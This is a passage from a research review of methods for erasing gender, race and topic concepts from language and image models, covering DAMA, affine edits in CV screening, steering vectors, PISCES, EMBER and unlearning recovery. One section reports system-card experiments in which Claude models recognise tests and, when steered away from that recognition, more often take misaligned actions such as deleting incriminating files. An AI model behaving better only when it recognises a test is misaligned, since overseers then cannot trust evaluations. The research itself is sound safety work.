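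Veloso and Schütze cite two 2025 papers that also report success with neuron ablation, one by Kavuri and colleagues and one by Yu and Ananiadou. Yu and Ananiadou also used StereoSet, which by itself can't show whether their edit spared factual gender. Veloso and Schütze did not test the gap-based method, so *GKnow* doesn't show whether that method would spare factual gender.

### Methods designed to keep the fact

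An edit can change what a layer writes to the residual stream instead of switching off whole neurons. *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (2023) introduced one such method, DAMA, which changes the weights of selected MLP layers. The paper reports less bias on three tests, including StereoSet, with performance on other tasks "almost unaffected". The edited model has the same number of parameters and takes no more compute to run.

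Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, describe the method and extend it. To find the stereotype, they use prompts such as "The salesperson laughed because", with 219 jobs that have no gender in their meaning:

1. Record the inputs that each prompt produces in the MLP.
2. Calculate which MLP output would make a gendered word most likely.
3. Find the directions in the MLP's actual output that vary together with these calculated outputs, and change the weights so that the layer no longer writes along them.

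DAMA requires choosing in advance how many directions to remove. Limisiewicz and colleagues replaced this step with LEACE, which determines the number from the data. They also proved that LEACE would leave factual gender intact under certain conditions, one of which is that the stereotype and the fact lie in directions at right angles to each other. They consider these conditions unlikely to hold in a real model, so their full method, 2DAMA, makes a compromise.

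2DAMA also runs prompts with 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen", and measures how strongly each dimension of the layer's output varies with the stereotype and with the fact. It keeps a dimension if the stereotype's part is smaller than t times the factual part, where the user chooses the threshold t. Suppose dimension A has values of 0.02 for the stereotype and 0.8 for the fact, and dimension B has 0.3 and 0.5. At t = 0.05, the limit is 0.04 for A and 0.025 for B, so 2DAMA keeps A and erases B, including B's factual part. At t = 1, it keeps both dimensions and therefore most of the stereotype.

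By contrast, the linear eraser SPLINCE preserves the chosen covariance exactly, where 2DAMA either keeps or erases a whole dimension.

To test the edits, Limisiewicz and colleagues used jobs that were not among the 219. People had rated each word from −1 (female) to 1 (male) for its stereotype, x_s, and for its factual gender, x_f. The researchers then fitted

P(he) − P(she) = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b

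The coefficient a_s measures how much the stereotype affects the pronoun, and a_f measures how much the word's meaning does. A perfect edit would bring a_s to zero and leave a_f unchanged. Each cell gives a_s and then a_f, with t = 0.05 for 2DAMA:

| Model | Unedited | DAMA | DAMA with LEACE | 2DAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234 / 0.311 | 0.144 / 0.205 | 0.118 / 0.171 | 0.128 / 0.187 |
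| Llama 2 13B | 0.244 / 0.322 | 0.099 / 0.160 | 0.098 / 0.159 | 0.119 / 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 / 0.333 | 0.069 / 0.090 | 0.084 / 0.157 | 0.140 / 0.209 |

DAMA removed almost three quarters of the factual effect in Llama 3, about the same share as it removed of the stereotype. 2DAMA preserved more of the factual effect, but across the three models it still removed 36% to 40% of it, along with 45% to 51% of the stereotype. Similarly, in each edited layer of Llama 2 13B, 2DAMA erased about 99% of the covariance with the stereotype, but also 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender.

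Dividing a_f by a_s gives a rough measure of how selective an edit is. In Llama 2 13B the ratio was 1.32 before editing, 1.62 after DAMA with LEACE and 1.73 after 2DAMA. The step that protects factual gender barely changed the ratio in Llama 2 7B (1.45 and 1.46) and lowered it from 1.87 to 1.49 in Llama 3. In these two models, 2DAMA seems to keep more factual gender mainly because it is a weaker edit.

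The test that Limisiewicz and colleagues used can detect the kind of damage that *GKnow* measures, because it estimates a_f separately, and their own figures show such damage. Their tests of general ability would have missed it, because 2DAMA raised the perplexity of Llama 2 13B, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, only from 19.68 to 19.90 and lowered its accuracy on a reasoning benchmark by at most 1.4 points. Their test for factual gender is narrower than *GKnow*, however, since it covers only pronouns that follow a job title or similar word, not names or questions about someone's gender.

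### Languages with grammatical gender

*GKnow* covers only English, two genders and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It tests stereotypes about jobs and character traits, but not subtler cues such as writing style. Veloso and Schütze leave open whether their results apply to larger models or to languages with grammatical gender.

Limisiewicz and colleagues edited ALMA-R, a translation model with 13 billion parameters, using prompts in which it had to translate a job title into German or Czech. They then tested it on WinoMT, a set of English sentences in which a pronoun reveals someone's gender and the translation has to use the matching form of that person's job title. The stereotype gap is how much better the model does when the person's gender fits the stereotype for the job, and the gender gap is how much better it does on men than on women.

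| Edit | German: stereotype / gender gap | Czech: stereotype / gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 / 3.7 | 26.3 / 2.1 |
| DAMA with LEACE | 20.5 / 10.0 | 21.6 / 17.7 |
| 2DAMA, t = 0.05 | 22.6 / 3.3 | 18.0 / 14.6 |
| 2DAMA, t = 1 | 22.1 / −10.1 | 22.4 / 7.2 |

Without protection for factual gender, the edit reduced the stereotype gap in both languages but made the model much worse on women than on men, especially in Czech. At t = 0.05, 2DAMA avoided this in German but not in Czech. Raising t to 1 halved the Czech gender gap but made the model better on women than on men in German. Translations from English also got worse. At t = 0.05, their score for character overlap with a reference translation fell from 58.1 to 54.8 in German and from 53.8 to 49.9 in Czech.

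The exact sizes are uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 14.4 instead of 22.6 for the German stereotype gap after what appears to be the same edit. In that table, an edit that used only German prompts lowered the Russian stereotype gap from 10.2 to 4.0 but raised the Russian gender gap from 25.7 to 31.3, so both the benefit and the damage carried over to another language.

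## Whether an edit holds on new prompts

Researchers usually find a gender direction with short, uniform prompts, but an employer would apply the edit to long CVs and to instructions that the researchers never saw. Karvonen and Marks (2025) provide the strongest evidence that an edit can still work under these conditions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, they took race and gender directions from synthetic prompts and used them to edit models screening real CVs.

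### Screening real CVs

Karvonen and Marks asked language models whether to interview applicants for IT jobs, using 111 CVs. They varied the names and pronouns on the same CV to suggest that the applicant was Black or White, and a woman or a man. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between two groups. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions not to discriminate, and the main results are averages over the four.

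The instructions worked in a plain setting like those of earlier studies, where the four open models had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, location and description of its culture, and in some tests by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of applicants. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, consistently in favour of Black and female applicants. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. The reasons models gave for their decisions never mentioned race or gender, so an employer could not have found the problem by reading them.

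The edit needs access to activations, so they could apply it only to the open models. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on synthetic prompts about decisions such as hiring and credit, and average the activations of each group over all tokens.
2. At each layer, subtract one group's average from the other's, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives one direction for race and one for gender.
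3. Find the midpoint between the two groups' average coordinates along each direction.
4. While the model reads a CV, apply an affine edit that moves the coordinates along both directions to these midpoints, at every token and every layer.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked when the CV gave no name but linked the applicant to the alumni network of a historically Black college (Howard University or Morehouse College) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of this preference. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige or region. They argue that race was part of the cause, because the edit reduced the preference using a race direction from prompts that signalled race in other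 ways.

The table shows what else changed. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | MMLU score | Interview rate, plain setting | Interview rate, realistic setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
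| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the realistic setting mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point gap between two groups of equal size by raising the lower one would raise the average by only 6 points, and this model's average rose by 13.5. The edit probably also made the model more lenient with everyone.

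Setting the coordinates to zero instead of the midpoint worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral in early trials, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suspect that Gemma-3's unusually large activations caused this. That fits the earlier example with coordinates of 10 and 14, where zeroing changed the activations far more than the midpoint edit did.

Dividing by the standard deviations helped protect Gemma-3's MMLU scores, but it also leaves part of the gap between the groups' averages in place. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the gap was (2, 1) and the standard deviations were 2 and 0.5, so dividing gives the direction (1, 2). Fixing the coordinate along this direction leaves a gap of (1.2, −0.6), which is 60% as long as the original. By the theorem behind LEACE, a linear probe could still detect gender. Karvonen and Marks wanted only to neutralise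 the effect of race and gender on decisions, and they expect the model to keep other associations with both. Their results are good evidence that the edited models barely use gender to choose whom to interview, but they don't show that gender can no longer be detected inside the models.

### A race subspace that did not transfer

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tried something similar with two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models accepted or rejected applicants to universities or jobs. Each profile gave a few qualifications, such as grades and the number of recommendation letters, and a name that suggested the applicant's race. Instructions not to discriminate did not help. One raised Gemma's bias in admissions by 45%, and others made it reject every applicant.

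To find where the models represent race, Nguyen and Tan used DAS, the method that learns which part of one activation to copy into another. They trained it to produce the decision the model would have made if the two applicants had swapped names. For Gemma, a 500-dimensional subspace worked best, about a quarter of the activation at the last token of a middle layer. Copying it gave the intended decision in up to 85% of cases. To remove the bias, they then gave all applicants the same average value in this subspace.

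They measure bias with BiasScore. For each set of qualifications, they record the model's decisions under an Asian, a Black, a Latino and a White name as 1 (accept) or 0 (reject) and take the standard deviation. BiasScore is 100 times the average of these standard deviations. A set scores 0 if all four decisions agree, 43.3 if one differs, and 50 if they split evenly.

The table shows the results for Gemma. In the last three rows, the subspace comes from admissions prompts written as ordinary sentences. The last column shows BiasScore after deleting 500 random dimensions instead.

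| Decision | BiasScore | Change in acceptance rate | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 13.54 → 5.75 | +5.0 points | 0 (rejects everyone) |
| Hiring, with its own subspace | 8.55 → 5.31 | +2.3 points | 0 (rejects everyone) |
| Hiring | 7.28 → 2.67 | +4.3 points | 3.95 |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.50 → 3.11 | −37.2 points | 6.52 |
| Admissions, race stated | 22.32 → 4.83 | +20.5 points | 23.03 |

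In Gemma, the race subspace from admissions also reduced bias in hiring, although deleting random dimensions reduced it by almost half. The edit failed when Nguyen and Tan rewrote the same information as a list. BiasScore fell, but only because Gemma accepted less than 4% of applicants, down from 41%. When the profile stated the applicant's race, the score fell to 4.83, but averaging the entire activation across applicants lowered it to 5.05, so the race subspace contributed little to the improvement. In Llama, the edit reduced bias in admissions by 32%, but it didn't work in hiring or carry over to any new setting.

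Fabien Roger got a similar result with gender in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. He trained a single direction at one layer so that copying the coordinate along it between sentences such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is" changed the model's predictions to match the sentence the coordinate came from. He trained it on simple sentences about what "she" or "he" took, but it also worked on harder sentences and in French.

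Roger later added a note to his post saying he was less excited about the technique. It worked much less well on web text in which he had automatically swapped pronouns and names, whereas removing the mean difference still worked reasonably well. Ablation along the gender direction also did not consistently reduce bias on benchmarks, though the note doesn't name the benchmarks or give figures.

### Why the results differ

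No experiment has changed the differences between these studies one at a time.

| | Karvonen and Marks | Nguyen and Tan | Roger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 12 to 27 billion | 2 and 3 billion | 6 billion |
| What they edited | One direction each for race and gender | 500 or 1,000 dimensions | One direction |
| How they found it | Difference between group averages | Effect on the decision | Effect on the next word |
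| Where they edited | Every layer and token | One layer, last token | One layer, every token |
| Where they measured bias | Yes/no decisions | Yes/no decisions | Bias benchmarks |

The way the direction was found probably explains much of this, and Roger's comparison on web text supports that explanation. A direction trained for its effect on the output can pick up anything that changes the answer on the training prompts. A 500-dimensional subspace trained on profiles written in one format could easily include information about grades or the layout of the prompt. Giving every applicant the same value in that subspace would then also remove some information about their qualifications, and a model told to be very selective might reject nearly all of them, which could explain what happened with the lists. Karvonen and Marks changed only two directions and averaged over 116 scenario templates,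 so their edit was less likely to remove unrelated information.

Editing every layer and token stops attention heads from copying information about race back from the applicant's name after the edit. This may be why Karvonen and Marks removed most of the bias, while Nguyen and Tan removed only about half. But such copying doesn't explain the failure on lists, which was that Gemma rejected nearly everyone, not that information about race came back.

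Some of the contrast comes from how bias is measured. In hiring, Nguyen and Tan's edit reduced BiasScore by only 38%, but it changed the gap in Gemma's acceptance rates from 7.5 points in favour of White applicants to 1.5 points in favour of Black applicants. This would count as a success by Karvonen and Marks's measure. A gap in rates can be small because decisions that favour one group offset decisions that favour another, whereas BiasScore counts both. A score of 5.31 means that the decision still depended on the name for 11% to 12% of profiles. Some of those decisions may have depended more on the particular name than on the race it suggests. The small gaps that Karvonen and Marks report could hide similar decisions.

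Both hiring studies use yes/no decisions, so the form of the outcome can't explain why they differ. It may, however, explain Roger's results on benchmarks. Suppose a model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" is spread evenly from −5 to 5 across CVs, and a name from the favoured group adds 0.6. The name then changes the decision for 6% of CVs. If an edit reduces the name's effect to 0.1, the name changes the decision for only 1%. On StereoSet, if the two sentences are otherwise equally likely, a preference of 0.1 counts as much as one of 0.6, so the same edit doesn't change the score.

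### Steering vectors that work backwards

Research on steering vectors gives a more detailed picture of how an edit's effect varies between prompts. Steering adds the same vector to every activation:

x' = x + λs

The steering vector s is usually the mean difference between activations with and without some behaviour, and λ is the strength. Unlike an affine edit, steering can't remove the difference between two groups. If their coordinates are 10 and 14, adding −2 gives 8 and 12, which are still 4 apart. But steering uses the same kind of direction as mean projection, and researchers have measured its effect on thousands of individual prompts.

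*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested steering vectors on 40 sets of two-option questions about a model's personality and conduct. In several sets, steering moved the answer in the wrong direction for almost half of the questions, partly because of how the options were labelled. For some behaviours, the model was easier to steer towards the intended answer when that answer was labelled "B" than when it was labelled "A", even though the training examples had used both equally often.

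Tan and colleagues also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The vectors usually still worked on these new prompts, but less well on average. They carried over best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly with the original and new prompts. This is a drawback because people mostly use steering to get behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering moved about a third of Llama 2 7B's answers the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. They tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, and none was clearly best. Steering vectors built from different prompts for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 but performed about equally well.

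Steering was more reliable when the differences in training activations between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions, and when the activations of the two classes overlapped little along the average difference. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

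Braun and colleagues are not sure that their results extend to affine edits, but directional agreement should matter there too. Suppose two CVs differ only in the applicant's gender, and the difference between their activations has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the average gender direction. Fixing the coordinate along that direction leaves √(1 − 0.3²), or about 95%, of the difference's length. A researcher could measure this similarity on a sample of real CVs before relying on the edit.

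*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) looks more closely at the reversals and sorts failed prompts into four groups. In the most common group, which makes up 30% to 90% of failures depending on the model family, the prompt's activation has a negative coordinate along the steering direction. The paper takes this to mean that the model doesn't encode the concept for that prompt. Another 10% to 27% of failures occur where the network is very sensitive to small changes. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) looks for ways to predict a vector's reliability before anyone uses it, based on how well the training activations separate.

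*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) attributes steering failures to the later layers. Adding a small multiple λ of the steering vector s changes the output by λ times the dot product of s with the output's gradient, and that gradient differs from prompt to prompt. With s = (1, 1), a gradient of (1, 0.2) gives a change of 1.2λ, but a gradient of (−0.5, 0.3) gives −0.2λ. The paper tests keeping only the part of the steering vector that lies along the directions to which behaviour is most sensitive. This reversed the intended effect in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer, on 53% to 100% of inputs. On this account, a steering vector can correctly represent the average difference between two classes and still shift the output the wrong way on some prompts.

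### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

AI developers have also used steering to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, the test is a poor guide to how it will behave in ordinary use. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report released with the model in June 2026, Anthropic writes that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that this has so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

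Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes an attempt to suppress these representations by steering the model away from one vector at a time. Some of the vectors were SAE features, including one for "fake or suspicious content" that had grown stronger during training, according to Transformer's news report *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Others were the difference in activations between paired prompts, such as one describing a simulated test and one describing a conversation with a user.

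| Test | Model mentions a test, before | Misaligned actions, before | Misaligned actions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities to misbehave (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the first test, every vector made the model mention tests less often, but only some made it misbehave. Steering with ten random features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions, so the size of the edit alone doesn't explain the result. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the vectors also contained something related to ethical behaviour, just as a gender direction can also include profession. When the model deleted incriminating files in one example, Anthropic also considered that the edit might have made its reasoning worse. Even at 9%, the misbehaviour rate was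 below the roughly 11% of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), at roughly the highest strength that didn't garble the text. The vector for testing versus conversation had the clearest effect. Steering away from testing made the model moderately more likely to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions in its system prompt, but it still almost never misbehaved in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests, or that it may treat signs of a test as signs of misuse, in which case the same caution would also protect it in real use.

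Anthropic then checked whether the model had stopped representing the test or only stopped mentioning it. The researchers applied an activation oracle, a model that describes in words what an activation contains, to 50 random tokens from each response in the blackmail test. They counted a response as aware if the description of any of those tokens suggested awareness of a test. Steering almost eliminated explicit mentions of a test. The rate of unspoken awareness by this measure fell substantially but "remained fairly high".

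The measure is strict because a response counts if even one token produces such a description. If 5% of tokens did so independently of one another, 92% of responses would count. At 2% of tokens, 64% would still count. Oracle errors would also keep the rate high.

Steering itself could also explain part of the result, because it leaves activations from tests and from ordinary conversations as far apart at the edited layer as before. Setting each activation's coordinate along the steering direction to a fixed midpoint, as Karvonen and Marks did for gender, would at least remove the difference along that direction.

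## Erasing a concept from the weights, or confining it during training

An affine edit or a steering vector works only while someone applies it. The weights stay as they were, so anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the edit. A company that lets others download its model therefore has to change the weights to remove a concept from it.

For a simple projection this is easy. If a layer multiplies a vector a by a matrix W and adds the result to the residual stream, projecting out a direction u gives

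Wa − u(u·Wa) = (W − uuᵀW)a

Replacing W with W − uuᵀW therefore has the same effect as projecting that output on every run. But later training can change the new weights. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) calls an edit persistent if it changes the weights, and robust if it also withstands attempts to recover the concept, such as hostile prompts or further training.

They erase topics such as Harry Potter and heroin, and have not been tested on gender. A topic is in one way easier to erase, because a model can lose all its information about Harry Potter and still be useful, but it must still represent the fact that a sister is female.

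### PISCES: editing features inside the weights

The output of an MLP is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each neuron:

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and vᵢ is a row of the layer's second weight matrix. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, use an SAE to edit these vectors. The SAE's training data were MLP outputs, and because those outputs are sums of the vectors vᵢ, it can also split each vᵢ into features. Their method, PISCES, has four steps:

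1. Multiply each feature's vector by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores. Keep the features whose highest- or lowest-scoring tokens mostly concern the topic, and check them by hand.
2. Measure how strongly each neuron's vector contains each of these features.
3. Select the vectors in which a feature has at least τ times its highest strength in any vector.
4. In the selected vectors, set that feature to −μ times its highest strength, rebuild the vector from its features, and write it back into the weights.

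Suppose three neurons contain a "Harry Potter" feature with strengths of 4, 3 and 1. With τ = 0.5 the cut-off is 2, so PISCES edits the first two neurons, and with μ = 2 it sets the feature to −8 in both. It leaves the third alone because rebuilding a neuron's vector introduces a small error, and many such errors together can damage the model. The negative value makes the edited neurons push the model away from Harry Potter whenever they are active.

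Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven topics, one at a time, from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared PISCES with other methods, including RMU, ELM and MEMIT. RMU fine-tunes a model so that its activations on the topic move towards random vectors, ELM trains small additional weights to change the model's output, and MEMIT edits individual facts. For each method, they tried 100 settings and kept the best. The models then answered open-ended questions about the erased topic and about similar ones, such as *Lord of the Rings* when Harry Potter had been erased. The last column shows scores after further training on text about the topic that did not contain the answers. All scores are percentages of the unedited model's score.

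| Model and method | Erased topic | Similar topics | General knowledge (MMLU) | Erased topic after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| Llama, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
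| Llama, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU were about equally good at suppressing the topic and sparing similar ones. After further training, the model edited with RMU regained almost all its knowledge of the topic, while the one edited with PISCES regained much less. But the PISCES model's score still rose from 7.7% to 65.4%, so most of the knowledge was recoverable. A low score after further training can also come from general damage. On Gemma, MEMIT did as well as PISCES on this measure, but it had also destroyed more than half of what the model knew about similar topics.

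PISCES can only erase what the SAE has learned to represent. In Gemma, it worked best on topics with clear features, such as golf and baseball, and worse on uranium, whose features were poor. Erasing topics that needed more features tended to do more damage to general knowledge, probably because errors accumulated. This is a serious restriction for gender, because a "female name" feature can fail to activate on "Lily", and gender involves many words.

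### Unable to say it, but able to recognise it

Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked only open-ended questions. Suslik and colleagues tested PISCES on eight of the topics and also asked each question in a multiple-choice version with four options. The models had largely stopped producing the correct answers but could often still pick them out of the four options. In Llama, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 5.3% on the open-ended questions, but only from 86.2% to 51.5% on the multiple-choice version, where guessing would give 25%. In Gemma, open-ended accuracy fell from 62.0% to 6.5% and multiple-choice accuracy from 74.2% to 60.5%.

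This fits PISCES's method of choosing features by the words they promote or suppress in the output. The same gap would matter in hiring, where a model that no longer writes "she" about a nurse might still use an applicant's gender when it chooses between "yes" and "no".

### EMBER: the part left in the embeddings

Suslik and colleagues suspected that erasure fails partly because most methods edit only the MLPs and leave the token embeddings alone. If the embedding of "Hogwarts" still encodes its connection with Harry Potter, further training could use that connection to relearn the erased concept. Their method, EMBER, edits the embeddings and can be added to any method that edits the MLPs.

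For each topic, they take 300 sentences about it from Wikipedia and 300 neutral ones, and collect all the tokens that occur in them. They then approximate each token's embedding as a sum of shared directions:

e_t = Y₁ₜz₁ + Y₂ₜz₂ + … + error

Each direction z can contribute to at most 1% of the tokens, so it tends to correspond to a small group of related ones, such as "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "wand". A direction is judged to belong to the topic if it passes two tests. First, its average contribution to tokens that occur only in the topic sentences must be more than twice its average contribution to tokens that occur only in the neutral ones. Second, a language model describes what the direction's tokens have in common, without knowing the topic, and then must judge that the description fits the topic. On average, 1.7 directions per topic passed in Gemma and 2.6 in Llama.

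The edit subtracts δ times the topic's part from the embedding of each affected token. Setting δ = 1 would remove exactly the part that the decomposition found, but larger values erased more, with most of the improvement coming by about δ = 50. At that strength, an embedding that contained one unit of a topic direction ends up with −49 units, so EMBER overcorrects much as PISCES does. The direction still matters, since EMBER on its own lowered Llama's multiple-choice accuracy from 84.4% to 45.8%, while random changes to the same embeddings, with their strength tuned in the same way, lowered it only to 76.9%.

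The next table shows the effect of adding EMBER to RMU and to CRISP, which fine-tunes a model to suppress SAE features that are active on the topic. Scores are multiple-choice accuracy, averaged over 18 topics. Before any edit, Gemma scored 73.3% and Llama 84.4%.

| Model and method | After the edit, without → with EMBER | After further training, without → with EMBER |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, RMU | 43.4% → 29.9% | 56% → 47% |
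| Gemma, CRISP | 32.9% → 29.2% | 55% → 42% |
| Llama, RMU | 22.8% → 22.2% | 70% → 47% |
| Llama, CRISP | 36.9% → 26.9% | 76% → 52% |

For RMU on Llama, EMBER made almost no difference to the score right after the edit, but further training then restored about 40% of the lost accuracy with EMBER and about 77% without it. The most robust combination was EMBER with SNMF, which removes topic directions from the MLP weights much as in the formula for W. Further training raised its score by only 6 points in both models, to 35% in Llama.

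On open-ended questions, EMBER slightly weakened the erasure. In Gemma, accuracy on the erased topic was 2.1% with CRISP alone and 10.1% with CRISP and EMBER together, but accuracy on similar topics rose from 41.9% to 69.1%. Suslik and colleagues tuned each combination separately on multiple-choice questions, so adding EMBER may have let them choose a gentler version of CRISP.

These results make it likely that the embeddings help a model relearn a topic. They don't show how much of the knowledge is stored in the embeddings, since Hase and colleagues found that an edit can change a fact even when it is made in a place that doesn't store that fact.

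EMBER changed at most 86 tokens in Gemma and 174 in Llama, and most of the disruption fell on words closely tied to the topic. After EMBER erased Harry Potter, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry. But after it erased Valentine's Day, Llama described "romance" only as a musical style, and got stuck in a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film.

The method would be difficult to apply to gender. It edits only tokens that do not occur in the neutral sentences, and 300 ordinary sentences would almost certainly contain "he" and "she", so it would leave those pronouns unchanged unless someone chose neutral text without them. "Sister" is also tied to gender at least as closely as "romantic" is to Valentine's Day, so an edit strong enough to work might leave the model unable to use the word. The edit also changes only English tokens, so its effect is limited to that language.

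### Reading the erased concept in a tiny network

In a large model, nobody can tell from the weights whether a concept is still there. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses two-layer networks, where this is possible. Each network receives a list of true and false values and must report whether any of several conditions holds, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". Each condition, called a clause, stands for one concept. After training, some first-layer neurons have large positive weights on exactly the inputs of a clause, so the researchers can read the clause from the weights.

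The researchers erased clauses in three ways. Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on the target clause. The task-vector method trains a copy to do better on it, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original network's weights. Distillation trains a second network to imitate the first, using only data without the target clause. They chose settings at which the network missed every case of the target clause but still recognised the other clauses.

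They then trained the edited networks further on three kinds of data and counted how many passes through the data (epochs) it took before the network again recognised 80% of the target cases. "Never" means the network did not reach 80% within 60 epochs. The second column gives the cosine distance between the old and new weights for a clause, which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

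| Erasure method | Distance from old weights | Target clause only | All clauses | Other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 7 | 9 | 37 (never in 54% of runs) |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 10 | 10 | 14 (never in 17% of runs) |
| Distillation | about 1 | 17 | never | never |

Gradient ascent and the task vector left the pattern of weights almost unchanged, and the erased clause often came back even when the new data did not contain it. For example, suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on each of four inputs and becomes active when their sum exceeds 3.5, so all four inputs must be true. If an edit reduces the weights to 0.8, the sum reaches only 3.2 and the neuron never becomes active. The clause seems to be gone, but the four weights still point in the same direction, and later training that raises them to 0.9 brings the clause back.

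Kodama and colleagues argue that the recovery reverses the erasure, because further training changed the weights almost entirely along the line the erasure had moved them. Across 13 settings that varied the size and number of clauses, an average of 91% to 100% of the change lay along this line. With four inputs per clause, the average for a random change would be about 42%. But the inputs of a clause all play the same role, so training may change their weights by similar amounts whether or not it is reversing the erasure, which would also give a high figure. The measure also doesn't distinguish a change back along the line from one further out. The return of the clause is firmer evidence that training reversed the erasure.

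Distillation did better because the second network had never learned the clause. That network still learned the clause within 17 epochs from examples of it alone, so quick relearning from direct examples does not prove that a network had kept anything. Recovery from data without the clause is much stronger evidence that it had. For the same reason, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and their colleagues left the answers out of their training text, though a model might still work out some answers from related facts. Whether large models recover concepts the way these small networks do is an open question.

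### Erased concepts that reappear in pictures

With image generators, anyone can see whether an erased concept has returned. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the text of a prompt. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two things an erasure method might do. It might change the guidance, so that the word "dog" steers the model towards something else, though the model can still draw dogs. Or it might make the model unlikely to produce pictures of dogs, whatever the input.

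The researchers used seven methods to erase ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The figures show how often a classifier recognised the erased concept in the resulting pictures. For the second column, an automated search looked for inputs that would bring the concept back. For the third, the edited model finished pictures that the original model had begun. The last column instead shows how often the edited model could still draw other concepts.

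| Method | Ordinary prompt | Input found by search | Picture begun by the original | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

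With an ordinary prompt, all seven methods seem to work. They differ on the other tests, which show that the four methods that do the least damage to unrelated concepts mostly redirected the prompt. UCE and ESD-x change only the layers through which the text guides the picture, so the model could still generate the concept when something other than the text guided it.

The three more resistant methods may succeed partly because they damage the model generally. After gradient ascent, the model failed to draw an unrelated concept almost half the time, so its failure to draw a dog is weaker evidence that it has lost the concept of a dog in particular. Even these methods left traces, as the model edited with a task vector could still recognisably fill in the missing part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

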